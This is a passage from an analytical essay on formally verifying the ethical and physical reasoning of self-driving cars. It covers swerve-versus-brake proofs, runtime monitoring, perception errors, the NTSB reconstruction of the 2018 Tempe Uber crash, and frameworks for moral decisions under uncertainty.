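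Passive safety would allow a robot to stop directly in front of a cyclist who has no time to react. Passive friendly safety rules that out, but it requires the robot to know more about the cyclist. The choice between them is partly moral, because it determines how much other people must do to avoid a collision. If an engineer writes that choice into the physics axioms, an ethicist might not look for it there.

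For passive safety, the required distance also includes how far an obstacle could move while the robot reacts and stops. If a pedestrian may walk toward the car at 2 m/s, the 32 m above becomes about 38 m.

If the robot fails to find a safe new curve, it can brake along its previous curve, which it has already found to be safe. Unlike the swerving car, it therefore always has a permitted action, provided that it started in a safe state and the model is accurate.

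Mitsch and colleagues simplified the model in several ways to keep the arithmetic manageable. They treat the robot as a point, and they measure its distance from an obstacle as the larger of the north–south and east–west distances (or the distances along any other two perpendicular axes). This measure can make the robot keep up to 41 percent farther away than necessary. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a faster proof, because the error is always on the side of caution.

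Another, less cautious simplification is that the model limits braking and turning separately, although on a real car they use the same grip. A robot in the model could brake at full power in a tight curve where a real one would skid. Engineers can compensate by entering a lower braking power, but the proof does not establish how much lower it must be.

### The safe following distance

Most obstacles on a highway are other cars traveling in the same direction. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye developed a set of rules for such traffic, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They observe that no car can be absolutely safe, because a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can do nothing if the cars around it all drive into it. They therefore aim for a car that never *causes* an accident, though it may be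 involved in one.

The minimum distance to the car in front is

*d*ₘᵢₙ = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/2*b*ᵣ − *v*_f²/2*b*_f

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's response time, and *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at *b*ᵣ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than *b*_f. The first three terms add up to the rear car's worst stopping distance, and the last is the front car's shortest.

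Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, *a* is 2 m/s², *b*ᵣ is 5 m/s² and *b*_f is 7 m/s². These values are invented because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the parameters to regulators. The rear car needs about 54 m to stop and the front car about 29 m, so the minimum gap is about 26 m. With a response time of 0.1 s, the minimum gap falls to about 14 m.

The subtraction makes dense traffic possible, but it assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 7 m/s². If the front car brakes at 9 m/s², the required gap rises from 26 m to 32 m, and a car that kept the minimum distance may crash. If the front car hits a stationary truck, it may stop almost at once, and the rear car would need nearly the whole 54 m.

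Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that values such as *b*_f are limits on what one can reasonably expect of other drivers, not necessarily physical limits. A driver who exceeds them in a dangerous situation becomes responsible for the resulting accident. The formula therefore supports two conclusions. If everyone stays within the limits and responds properly, there is no collision. If someone doesn't, any collision is not the fault of the car that followed the rules. An ethical axiom that requires the car to protect its passengers needs the first conclusion, while the second is more useful for the manufacturer's legal defense.

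Writing such rules formally also exposes mistakes in them. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, specified the rules for a straight road and found some inconsistencies in the original rules. They examined nine automatic verification tools and concluded that none could express the problem. The 2025 highway proof handles a similar problem with an interactive prover, but it covers only one lane and no sideways movement.

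### What an action leaves unchanged

A swerve moves the car sideways but does not move the obstacle or dry the road. People take this for granted, but a proof in ordinary first-order logic cannot establish where the obstacle will be a moment later unless an axiom covers it. With three actions and fifty facts about the road, an engineer might have to write up to 150 axioms about what stays the same. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called this difficulty the *frame problem*.

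One solution is the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986 and which is part of the logic that ShadowProver uses. Its axioms specify which events make a fact true and which make it false. Under a general axiom of inertia, a fact that is true stays true until an event ends it. For example, if the next lane is clear and no vehicle enters it, the lane is still clear a second later.

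To use this axiom, the prover has to establish that no vehicle entered the lane, usually by assuming that the known events are the only ones that occurred. This makes the reasoning defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion. If the sensors detect a motorcycle moving into the lane, the prover has to withdraw "the lane is still clear", along with the proof that the car ought to swerve.

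In differential dynamic logic, as Platzer explains, nothing changes unless the program specifies how. All 150 axioms are replaced by one, which states that running a program cannot make a formula false if the formula mentions none of the variables the program changes.

The disadvantage is that anything the engineers leave out of the program is assumed not to change. If the program has no motorcycle in it, the lane remains clear in every run, and the prover will certify the swerve. Because the engineers don't know what a motorcyclist will do, they have to include the motorcycle and allow it any acceleration within its limits, and the proof then has to hold for all of them.

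Premise P3 of the swerve proof, that the rest of the path is clear, depends on an unstated assumption of this kind. The car needs about 1.6 s from detection to finish moving over and straighten out, and in that time a motorcycle traveling at 30 m/s gains 16 m on it. The sensors can establish only that the lane is clear now. Proving that it will stay clear also requires a limit on how fast other vehicles can arrive, and the car has to check the lane behind it as well as ahead.

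### The case for braking in a straight line

In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argues that a car facing an unavoidable collision should never swerve. The argument addresses philosophers' dilemmas about whom a car should hit, but it could also undermine the swerve proof because it relies on physics that is mostly missing from F1 to F4.

Davnall's argument starts from the fact that a car is dangerous because it is moving, so the best way to reduce the danger is to slow down as much as possible. Davnall cites a study by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander in which a pedestrian's risk of dying was more than twice as high at 50 km/h as at 40 km/h, and more than five times as high as at 30 km/h.

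Davnall explains that braking and steering share the tires' limited grip. Grip used for steering is not available for braking, so if a swerving car hits something, it does so at a higher speed than if it had only braked. If braking and steering together need more grip than the tires have, the tires slide and lose some of their grip, and the car may spin. It may then crash sideways, and the side of a car protects its occupants poorly. Davnall quotes D. C. Richards's figures for a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact, which are 3 percent from the front and 25 percent from the side.

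Swerving could still be better if the car could determine that the other collision would do much less harm, but Davnall argues that it can't. Its sensors scan a crowd from the side, so they can't count the people at the back, and they can't measure how frail anyone is. Pedestrians may also jump into the path of the swerve. Since manufacturers install the same policy in every car, they should choose the one that is least risky in general, which is to brake hard in a straight line.

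Davnall's main argument is a convincing answer to the usual dilemmas, but Davnall stipulates that both braking and swerving lead to a collision and that no other vehicle is involved. The argument does not apply to the swerve example, because the next lane is clear and swerving avoids a collision.

Davnall does discuss a case closer to the example, in which a pedestrian steps in front of an empty car on a straight road with flat verges. To swerve safely, the car would have to establish that it can steer sharply enough, that the grip is consistent, and that the verge has no hidden bumps or ditches. Davnall thinks it very unlikely that a car could establish all this, and concludes that self-driving cars should not swerve in any emergency where their own motion is the main danger. This much broader conclusion depends on how much the car can establish.

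Ditches are not a concern if the next lane is paved, and a car that changes lanes in ordinary traffic already has to detect whether that lane is free. Grip is harder to know in advance, but the swerve in the example would still clear the obstacle if the friction coefficient were 0.41 instead of 0.7. The car would then need about 42 m of clear road to straighten out, instead of 33 m.

The budget also lets a car brake hard while steering, because the two forces act at right angles and do not simply add up. A car that uses 60 percent of its grip for steering still has 80 percent for braking, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. In the example, the car could steer at 2.6 m/s² while braking at 6.4 m/s², and it would just clear the obstacle, moving at about 12 m/s. If it braked in a straight line, it would hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s, so steering reduces its braking very little here.

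This calculation also shows a flaw in the swerve proof. The proof is valid, but it assumes F1, which rules out braking and swerving together. A real car can do both at once, and doing so is probably better than the maneuver the proof supports.

The remaining part of Davnall's argument is the risk that the swerve goes wrong. If braking certainly leads to a frontal impact at 30 mph, and a failed swerve leads to a side impact at the same speed, Richards's figures imply that swerving is safer for the driver if it fails less than roughly 12 percent of the time. At that failure rate, the 25 percent risk from a side impact becomes an overall risk of 3 percent, the same as in the frontal impact. This estimate ignores everyone outside the car, and a pedestrian in the next lane would change the answer.

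The swerve is therefore defensible when the obstacle is a crate and the car has good evidence that the lane is clear and will stay clear. If the obstacle is a child who might run either way, Davnall's advice is better, and the car is not justified in assuming P2 and P3. The disagreement is mostly about how often a car will have good enough evidence. Davnall expects such cases to be extremely rare, but gives no measurements of how reliably cars detect a free lane.

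### Detecting that the model is wrong

No list of physics axioms is complete. F1 to F4, for example, omit tire temperature, crosswinds and the slope of the road. Critics can always find another omission, and adding an axiom for each would slow the proofs without completing the list. Platzer makes a version of this objection when he points out that renaming the file for a proved model of a bouncing ball to "car.kyx" doesn't make any car safer.

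Platzer responds by checking the model against reality while the system runs, using a method called ModelPlex. It takes a proved model and derives a formula that relates measurements before and after each step. As long as the measurements satisfy the formula, the system is behaving as the proof requires. If they don't, a simple fallback, such as braking, takes over.

Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a toy car on a line that must stay at a positive position *p*. Its controller sets a new velocity *v* at least every *T* seconds, and the formula requires *p* + *Tv* > 0. If the car is at 3 m and *T* is 0.5 s, the monitor accepts a velocity of −5 m/s, which leaves the car at 0.5 m or more. It rejects −7 m/s, which could take the car to −0.5 m. The monitor uses only the controller's inputs and outputs, so the controller can be a neural network even if nobody understands how it works.

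A second type of monitor checks the physics. Platzer's bouncing-ball model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball loses some speed, so it violates the formula, and the monitor shows that the assumption is unrealistic.

Prebet and colleagues tested monitoring on a neural network they had trained in a highway simulator. When the car in front braked hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With a monitor that replaced its unsafe choices with braking, it crashed in none. Every run started in a state from which the proof guarantees that braking is enough to prevent a crash.

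This is strong evidence that a monitor can make a bad controller safe within the model. The same experiment also shows how easily a model can fail to match its environment. In the simulator's default configuration, the "brake" action could make the car accelerate, because it only lowered a target speed that might still be above the current speed. Prebet and colleagues had to train a new network with different settings. Even then, the simulated traffic departed from the model so often that a full physics check would have switched off one of their protective methods most of the time, so they limited the check to the most safety-critical conditions.

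In some runs of a second network, the car crashed even though it braked as the proof required. These crashes disappeared when the simulator calculated the motion in smaller time steps. The error was in the simulator rather than the proof, but a monitor that detects a mismatch between them cannot determine which is wrong.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) covers the part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that steers a car along a planned path. A realistic model of this controller uses sines and cosines, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult. Ishii therefore proved the properties for a coarser model that describes each target point from the car's perspective, then checked whether recordings of simulated drives met that model's conditions.

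With a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, about 84 percent of the recorded segments in a simple simulator satisfied all the conditions, and the car reached its target in all of those. In a more detailed simulator, about 77 percent satisfied the conditions. The proof provides no guarantee for the remaining segments, although the car reached its target in some of them.

These results concern gentle driving. The controller limited its acceleration commands to 1 m/s², but the swerve needs almost seven times as much. The more realistic of Ishii's two models also assumes that the wheels roll without sliding sideways, an assumption that is least accurate when a car uses all its grip. Neither the highway proof nor the Autoware study therefore supports premise F3 for an emergency swerve.

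Monitoring would also help the swerving car less than it helps a car in ordinary traffic. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors measure only part of what matters. Friction, for example, is something a car cannot measure directly in advance. If the friction coefficient is really 0.35, the swerve will fail. A monitor might detect after 0.2 s that the car is moving sideways too slowly, but by then the car has no safe fallback. If it then brakes in a straight line, it hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s, compared with 16 m/s if it had braked from the start.

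## From sensor data to statements a proof can use

The swerve proof takes four inputs from perception: friction, the car's speed, the obstacle's position and the claim that the rest of the path is clear. The prover treats all four as true, but sensors produce only estimates.

A typical object detector picks out part of a camera image or a cluster of laser points and gives it a label, such as "truck", with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software estimates the distance. Suppose the result is "truck, score 0.62, 22 m away, give or take 3 m". A simple translation program compares the score with a threshold, perhaps 0.5. It would write nothing for a score of 0.48, but for 0.62 it writes the formulas "there is an obstacle" and "the obstacle is 22 m ahead".

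The formulas omit the detector's confidence score, the margin of error, the other labels that almost fit, the sensor that took the reading and often the time. The prover therefore treats an object that barely passed the threshold the same as an unmistakable one. Adding the score to the formula would not fully solve the problem, because a score is not necessarily a probability. If a poorly calibrated detector gives a thousand objects a score of 0.9, it might have labeled only 700 of them correctly.

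*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner could still behave unethically because of errors in translating sensor data into statements. In the swerve example, we can calculate how large an error must be to matter.

### How much error the swerve tolerates

Suppose first that the friction coefficient is 0.4 instead of 0.7, and the car's software knows this. The car can then accelerate at no more than 3.9 m/s², and moving 2 m sideways takes about 1 s. The swerve needs about 22.2 m of road, including the delay, but the obstacle is 22 m away, so swerving is no longer harmless. Braking isn't harmless either, because it would end in a collision at about 16 m/s. E2 therefore implies nothing, and the prover finds no proof. This failure is safe because the software can detect it and use its fallback.

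Suppose the friction coefficient is 0.7, as in the original example, but the obstacle is 17 m away while the percept premise puts it at 22 m. Every step of the proof is still valid. But the swerve needs 17.3 m, so when the car reaches the obstacle it has moved only 1.93 m sideways and hits the edge at 20 m/s. Braking would have reduced the speed to about 14 m/s. At 20 m/s, a reading that is a quarter of a second old is enough to cause this 5 m error.

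The table lists how far each quantity can differ from its value in the proof before the swerve fails, if all the others are correct:

| Quantity | Value in the proof | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the obstacle | 22 m | At least 17.3 m |
| Friction coefficient | 0.7 | At least 0.41 |
| Speed | 20 m/s | At most about 25 m/s |
| Sideways movement needed | 2 m | At most 3.4 m |
| Delay | 0.1 s | At most 0.34 s |

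These margins are fairly generous, but errors can combine. A distance of 19 m and a friction coefficient of 0.55 are each within their limits, but together they make the swerve fail, because it needs 19.2 m at that friction.

Engineers can keep some of the lost information by using ranges in the percept premises. Suppose the premises state that the obstacle is between 19 and 25 m away and that the friction coefficient is between 0.6 and 0.8. The prover must then show that the car ought to swerve for every combination of these values. In the worst case for swerving, 19 m and 0.6, the car needs 18.5 m to swerve, so it clears the obstacle. The prover must also rule out braking. Even in the best case for braking, 25 m and 0.8, the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s, which is above the threshold of 5 m/s. The proof therefore holds for the whole range.

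If the range extended to 26 m, the proof would fail because braking might then end in a collision at less than 5 m/s, which is harmless under E1. The prover could still show that swerving is harmless, but not that the car ought to swerve. Under a sensible ethical axiom for uncertain situations, the car should choose an action that is certainly harmless over one that only might be.

Ranges can be wrong too, but we can use the proof to bound the chance that such errors make the conclusion false. If each of the four percept premises has at most a 2 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 8 percent, whether or not the errors are related. If the physics and ethical axioms are true, the conclusion is therefore at least 92 percent likely to be true. With forty such premises, that minimum would fall to 20 percent, which is a good reason to use few of them in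 a proof.

### What anyone can guarantee about a detector

Engineers can obtain a figure like 2 percent with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed. It works even for a neural network that nobody understands. Engineers run the network on, say, 999 recorded objects whose true distances they know, and sort its errors from smallest to largest. If the 980th error is 3 m, the network's estimate for a new object will be within 3 m of the truth with at least 98 percent probability.

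The guarantee holds only if the new object comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones. It is also an average over that mix, so the network could do much worse than 98 percent in heavy rain if rain was rare in the recordings. Emergencies are rare in ordinary driving, so recordings of it provide little support for a premise the car needs in an emergency.

For some networks, formal verification can prove that a small change to an image, such as making every pixel slightly brighter, will not change the label. This rules out certain failures, but it does not prove that the original label was right. To prove that a detector recognizes all pedestrians, engineers would need a formula that defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody has one. The highway safety proof of Prebet and colleagues avoids this difficulty because its neural network controls the car and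 does not have to recognize objects.

### A lane with nothing detected in it

Premise P3, that the rest of the path is clear, is harder to support than the other percept premises. The software usually infers that the next lane is empty from two claims, that no detector has reported an object there and that some detector would have reported one if it were there.

The second step is false if a van hides a motorcycle or slush covers a sensor. Engineers may rely on it without noticing, because many logic-based systems make the *closed-world assumption*, which treats any fact they cannot prove as false. This assumption works well for an airline timetable, where a flight that isn't listed doesn't exist, but it is dangerous for a lane that the sensors can only partly observe.

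A safer translation distinguishes space the sensors have observed to be empty from space they have not observed. Lidar can provide positive evidence of emptiness, because a laser pulse that returns from the road surface must have passed through the air in between. But the space between beams remains unobserved. Neighboring beams 0.2 degrees apart are about 12 cm apart at 33 m, where the swerving car would finish straightening out.

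A lack of detections is also weaker evidence for P3 in heavier traffic. Suppose the detectors miss 1 percent of vehicles. If the next lane is occupied 10 percent of the time, then a lane with no detections has about a 0.1 percent chance of being occupied. On a busy road where the lane is occupied 60 percent of the time, the chance is about 1.5 percent. The sensor readings and the formula are the same in both cases, but the premise is more than ten times as likely to be false on the busy road.

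### Contradictory and late reports

A car with several sensors will also receive reports that conflict. Suppose the lidar software reports an obstacle, while the camera software classifies the same patch of road as a shadow and reports that there is no obstacle. In classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, these two premises entail everything:

1. There is an obstacle ahead (lidar).
2. There is an obstacle ahead or the car ought to accelerate (1, because an "or" statement is true if either part is true).
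3. There is no obstacle ahead (camera).
4. The car ought to accelerate (2, 3).

Every step is valid, and the same method would also prove that the car ought not to accelerate. Even an unimportant disagreement between sensors can cause this. If the radar reports a distance of 22.0 m and the lidar reports 21.6 m, the formulas contradict the axiom that an object is at only one distance at a time. Stating each reading as a range would avoid this particular contradiction, provided the ranges overlap.

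Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, consider conflicting reports practically inevitable when several artificial agents report to one that has to decide. One agent may report a statement and another its negation, while a third recommends believing neither and suggests a different statement with a certain likelihood. The deciding agent may have to act before anyone can resolve the conflict.

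Late information causes a different problem. Classical logic is *monotonic*, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Suppose a cyclist appears in the next lane after the prover has concluded that the car ought to swerve. Adding "there is a cyclist in the next lane" to the premises doesn't invalidate the proof, because all the premises it used are still there. The new statement also contradicts P3, so the prover can now derive any statement.

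The simplest remedy is to discard all the percept premises and write new ones several times a second. A premise about the cyclist then replaces P3 in the next round. But if the detector misses the cyclist in the following round, P3 and the proof both return. A system without memory of earlier rounds may keep changing its decision, and it cannot calculate how fast anything is moving.

In defeasible reasoning, the logic itself allows conclusions to be withdrawn. Its rules create presumptions, such as "if the sensors detect nothing in the lane, presume that it is clear". The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways to defeat such a presumption. Detecting a cyclist gives a reason to believe that the lane is occupied. Mud on the sensor removes the reason for thinking that the lane is clear, without giving any reason to think that it is occupied. A classical prover has no direct way to express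 this second kind of defeat.

Defeasible reasoning also keeps contradictions from spreading. The lidar report supports one argument and the camera report supports another, and the system compares them before it uses either conclusion elsewhere. In Pollock's program OSCAR, as Bringsjord and colleagues describe it, every starting premise has a strength between 0 and 1, and only an argument from stronger premises can defeat a weaker one. Pollock did not regard these strengths as probabilities and held that an argument is as strong as its weakest link. The weakest-link rule can be seriously misleading. If ten independent premises are each 80 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 11 percent.

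Bringsjord and colleagues object to OSCAR for other reasons. It does not represent the individual steps of its uncertain arguments in a form a program can check, and it is limited to first-order logic, which cannot handle statements about beliefs soundly. They want every step, including an argument by analogy, to follow an explicit pattern, so that a computer can check it as easily as modus ponens. This would make the reasoning easier to audit, but a step can follow its pattern and still lead to a false conclusion. They also want the system to attempt problems that no program can solve in every case, which is ambitious because the system may have only a third of a second to answer.

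Comparing strengths cannot settle a conflict between equally strong arguments. If the lidar and the camera disagree and are equally reliable, a system that accepts neither report has no premise about whether there is an obstacle. Whether the car should then brake depends on what would happen if each report were wrong. On an empty road, braking for a shadow does little harm, while failing to brake for a child could be fatal.

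Withdrawing a conclusion also does not undo the actions the car has already taken because of it. Suppose the cyclist appears 0.4 s after the car detected the obstacle. The car is then 14 m from the obstacle and already sliding sideways at about 2 m/s. Even if it could switch to full braking at once, it would hit the obstacle at more than 14 m/s, compared with 11 m/s if it had braked from the start.

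### The Tempe crash

The death that Giancola and colleagues believe logic could have prevented, that of a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the system had recorded. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system classified the woman as follows:

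| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
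| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it did not use her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary, and it generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it. Its designers had not provided for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk.

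The sensors therefore detected her early enough, but the software translated their data into false statements about her movement. Until 1.5 s before impact, the system in effect represented her as a nearby object outside the car's path. That premise would have given a theorem prover no basis for concluding that the car ought to brake.

The system recognized the danger 1.2 s before impact but did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The delay was meant to avoid extreme maneuvers after false alarms. After that second, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 s before impact, when the car was traveling at 39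 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down at her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures, including its inadequate supervision of operators. So even if better reasoning software would have prevented the death, several other changes could have prevented it too.

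### Whether an adjudicator would have prevented it

Giancola and colleagues propose a car with several automated reasoners and an *adjudicator*, a program that weighs the reasoners' arguments when their conclusions conflict. Each belief has one of 13 strength levels. Zero means the evidence is evenly balanced, positive levels mean belief, and negative levels mean disbelief. Level 1 means "more likely than not" and level 2 means "likely".

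In their reconstruction, the first reasoner copies Uber's system. It believes at level 1 that the woman is not moving, so it concludes that the car will not hit her and does not need to brake. The second reasoner keeps her earlier positions regardless of how the system classifies her. Once the lidar detects her, it believes at level 2 that she is moving and has not noticed the car, so it concludes that they will collide and the car needs to brake. The adjudicator accepts the second argument because it is stronger. Giancola and colleagues justify its greater strength by noting that it relies on several observations instead of one.

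ShadowProver generated simplified versions of the two arguments in 0.35 s and 0.32 s. If the car had begun to brake 0.35 s after the lidar first detected the woman, it would have had 4.85 s left. No program could yet produce the full arguments, so these times are for an easier problem than the one the car would have faced.

At 44 mph with 4.85 s left before impact, the car could have stopped in time by braking at only about 2 m/s², which would not have triggered the emergency rule and its one-second wait. Uber's system could brake at up to 7 m/s² but had to build up to this gradually, and under those limits the car needed about 42 m to stop. Even a correct prediction a little over 2 s before impact would have been enough.

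The weaker part is how the second reasoner would have obtained its premises. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical source that Giancola and colleagues used, the system could not determine the woman's speed when the lidar first detected her. The radar had measured her position 0.4 s earlier. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves less than 0.6 m in that time, while a one-degree error in the direction the radar measured would shift her position by almost 2 m at that distance. The first two readings might therefore not have justified the belief that she was moving. But the car had almost three more seconds to gather better evidence, so this objection mainly means that the argument would apply later.

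The belief that she had not noticed the car is harder to justify. She becomes visible in the recording from the driving system's forward camera only about 2 s before impact. At 5.2 s before impact, the reasoner could not have determined from any camera image where she was looking, so Giancola and colleagues must have supplied this premise themselves.

An object's movement does not prove that it will hit the car. A truck in the next lane also moves, and a car that inferred danger from movement alone would keep braking for ordinary traffic. The reasoner needs the object's direction, which Uber's system got wrong even when it had some tracking history. At 3.9 s and again at 2.5 s before impact, it predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles would do so. Keeping her earlier positions would have helped only if the reasoner had also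 given them more weight than that assumption. The reconstruction covers a single crash, so it provides no evidence about false alarms, which were the reason for Uber's one-second wait.

Software that used no adjudicator also did well when engineers simulated the crash. Uber's revised software keeps an object's history when it reclassifies the object, and it allows for people who cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation, it classified the woman correctly 4.5 s before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 s before it. The car's original Volvo emergency braking system was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so its result is optimistic.

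The second reasoner's conclusion would therefore very plausibly have saved her life, but it is much less clear that the car needed formal logic to reach it. The essential change was to keep a record of where she had been. An adjudicator does have the advantage of recording which argument won and why, which would help investigators after a crash. It could also make an existing tracking system more cautious, provided that its reasoners do not all depend on the same faulty data. Several readings from one badly adjusted lidar, for example, are not independent evidence.

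### Choosing when the outcome is uncertain

A car clearly ought to brake for a pedestrian, so the Tempe case tests perception much more than ethics. Other decisions remain difficult even after the system has established the facts it will reason from, because each action could turn out well or badly.

In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds over New York. The crew landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. Bringsjord's laboratory later used the case to study how an artificial agent should act when it has an obligation but its beliefs may contradict each other. The agent weighs the conflicting arguments by their likelihood, and a planning program searches for the actions most likely to fulfill the obligation. In this case, the agent chooses the river as the place to land.

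The agreement with the crew is encouraging but not a strong test, because the researchers knew how the flight had ended when they wrote the premises. The answer also depends on likelihoods that can change within seconds. In simulations for the official investigation, pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway at LaGuardia Airport in seven of thirteen attempts. When the investigators added a 35-second delay for recognizing the problem and deciding what to do, the simulated aircraft crashed.

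A system that maximizes its chance of fulfilling an obligation also ignores how badly an attempt can fail. Suppose it must save everyone aboard. One plan has a 60 percent chance of doing so, but if it fails, all 155 people die. Another has a 50 percent chance, but if it fails, two people die. The system would choose the first plan, even though it causes an average of 62 deaths and the second causes an average of one.

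In *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira bring probabilities into the logic itself by combining a logic program for making decisions with P-log, a language for probabilistic inference. They use preferences to select among the possible moral judgments. Using probabilities avoids the coarse strength levels, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) uses a method from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The agent imagines each way an action could turn out and asks whether, looking back from that outcome, the decision would still be defensible given what the agent knew at the time. The paper's example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who loses the toss can still defend the decision, because there was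 a good chance of something much better than an apple, while someone who takes the apple has no similar defense for passing up the toss.

Their program turns this into arguments. Each possible outcome of each action begins with the argument that the action was acceptable. An outcome of another action defeats this argument if the answer to two questions is yes:

- Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other outcome did not?
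- Was this action more likely to violate the principle than the other action?

For a utilitarian principle, the questions compare the values of the outcomes and the expected value of each action. The program then selects the action whose undefeated outcomes have the highest total probability. It accepts exact probabilities and words such as "probable", which stands for 75 percent, give or take 12.

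Kolker and colleagues tested the program on a university library system. A student is preparing for a test at the last minute, and the system knows from other students' borrowing records which book would help. If it recommends the book, the student's chance of passing rises from 30 to 54 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that the other students will find out how it used their data. The result depends on the values:

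| What counts | Decision |
|---|---|
| Only whether the student passes | Recommend |
| Discovery is as bad as passing is good | Recommend |
| Discovery is five times as bad as passing is good | Do not recommend |
| Discovery is immeasurably worse | Do not recommend |
| Passing is good, but misusing data is forbidden | Do not recommend |

The third result is very close. Recommending the book has an average value of 0.54 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.29, and not recommending it has a value of 0.30. If the chance of discovery were 4 percent instead of 5, the program would recommend the book. In the last case, the ban defeats every argument for recommending the book. The argument for not recommending it survives only if the student passes anyway, so not recommending wins by 0.3 to 0.

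When all the values are on a single scale, the method selects the action with the highest average value, because the second question can always be answered in that action's favor. The method goes beyond averaging when it combines different theories or treats some values as incomparably more important than others. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that a value in the more important class takes priority however unlikely it is, so a tiny chance of a holiday could outweigh a lifetime supply of apples.

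The swerve example has a similar problem. Suppose braking certainly causes serious harm, while swerving causes none if it works and serious harm if it fails. Under a simple rule against causing harm, the method selects swerving even if it has only a 1 percent chance of success, because a 99 percent chance of harm is still lower than certain harm. But if the swerve fails, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 20 m/s, compared with 11 m/s after braking. If harm is proportional to impact energy, swerving is better on average only if it fails less than about 31 percent of the time. The system therefore needs to represent how serious each harm is, not just whether harm occurs.

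Kolker and colleagues had to give their program all the possible outcomes, and they left the problem of finding them to future work. In 2025 researchers combined hypothetical retrospection with a planning algorithm that looks several decisions ahead. They represent a situation as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, the available actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The planner searches for a course of action that is ethically acceptable under several moral theories. It can also take ordinary goals and costs into account. The researchers tested it on a standard problem in machine ethics, whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

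The planner works in advance, so it helps only in emergencies that engineers have foreseen, and they must also estimate the probabilities. A theorem proved before the trip is likewise limited to foreseen emergencies. According to *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025), building a single architecture that combines sophisticated ethical theories with systems that learn and adapt is an open challenge.

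An ordinary Markov decision process also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. It can represent a 10 percent chance that the tires will slip during a swerve, but not a 10 percent chance that the obstacle is 17 m away when the sensors report 22 m. Partially observable versions can represent both because they assign a probability to every state the car might be in. They are much harder to solve, and their initial probabilities still have to come from the sensors.

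## Writing an ethical theory as axioms

Even with perfect sensors and an exact model of its tires, a car would still need ethical axioms to determine what it ought to do, and engineers could choose very different ones. Bringsjord and Sen outline how to state two well-known theories precisely enough for a prover. Each is a *biconditional*, a statement of the form "if and only if":

- **Act utilitarianism.** An action is obligatory if and only if it produces more utility than any other action the agent can perform at that time.
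- **A rule-based theory in the style of Kant.** An action is obligatory if and only if a fixed set of duties entails that the agent performs it.

With O(*x*) for "the agent ought to do *x*" and *u* for utility, the two axioms are roughly:

O(*x*) ↔ *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) for every other available action *y*

O(*x*) ↔ duties + physics axioms + percept premises ⊢ the agent does *x*

Bringsjord and Sen's version of the second axiom mentions only the duties, but a prover needs the other premises to apply them to a particular car. Bringsjord and Sen also describe such duties as wholly independent of consequences, which is too strong for driving, because whether an action counts as steering into someone depends on what happens next.

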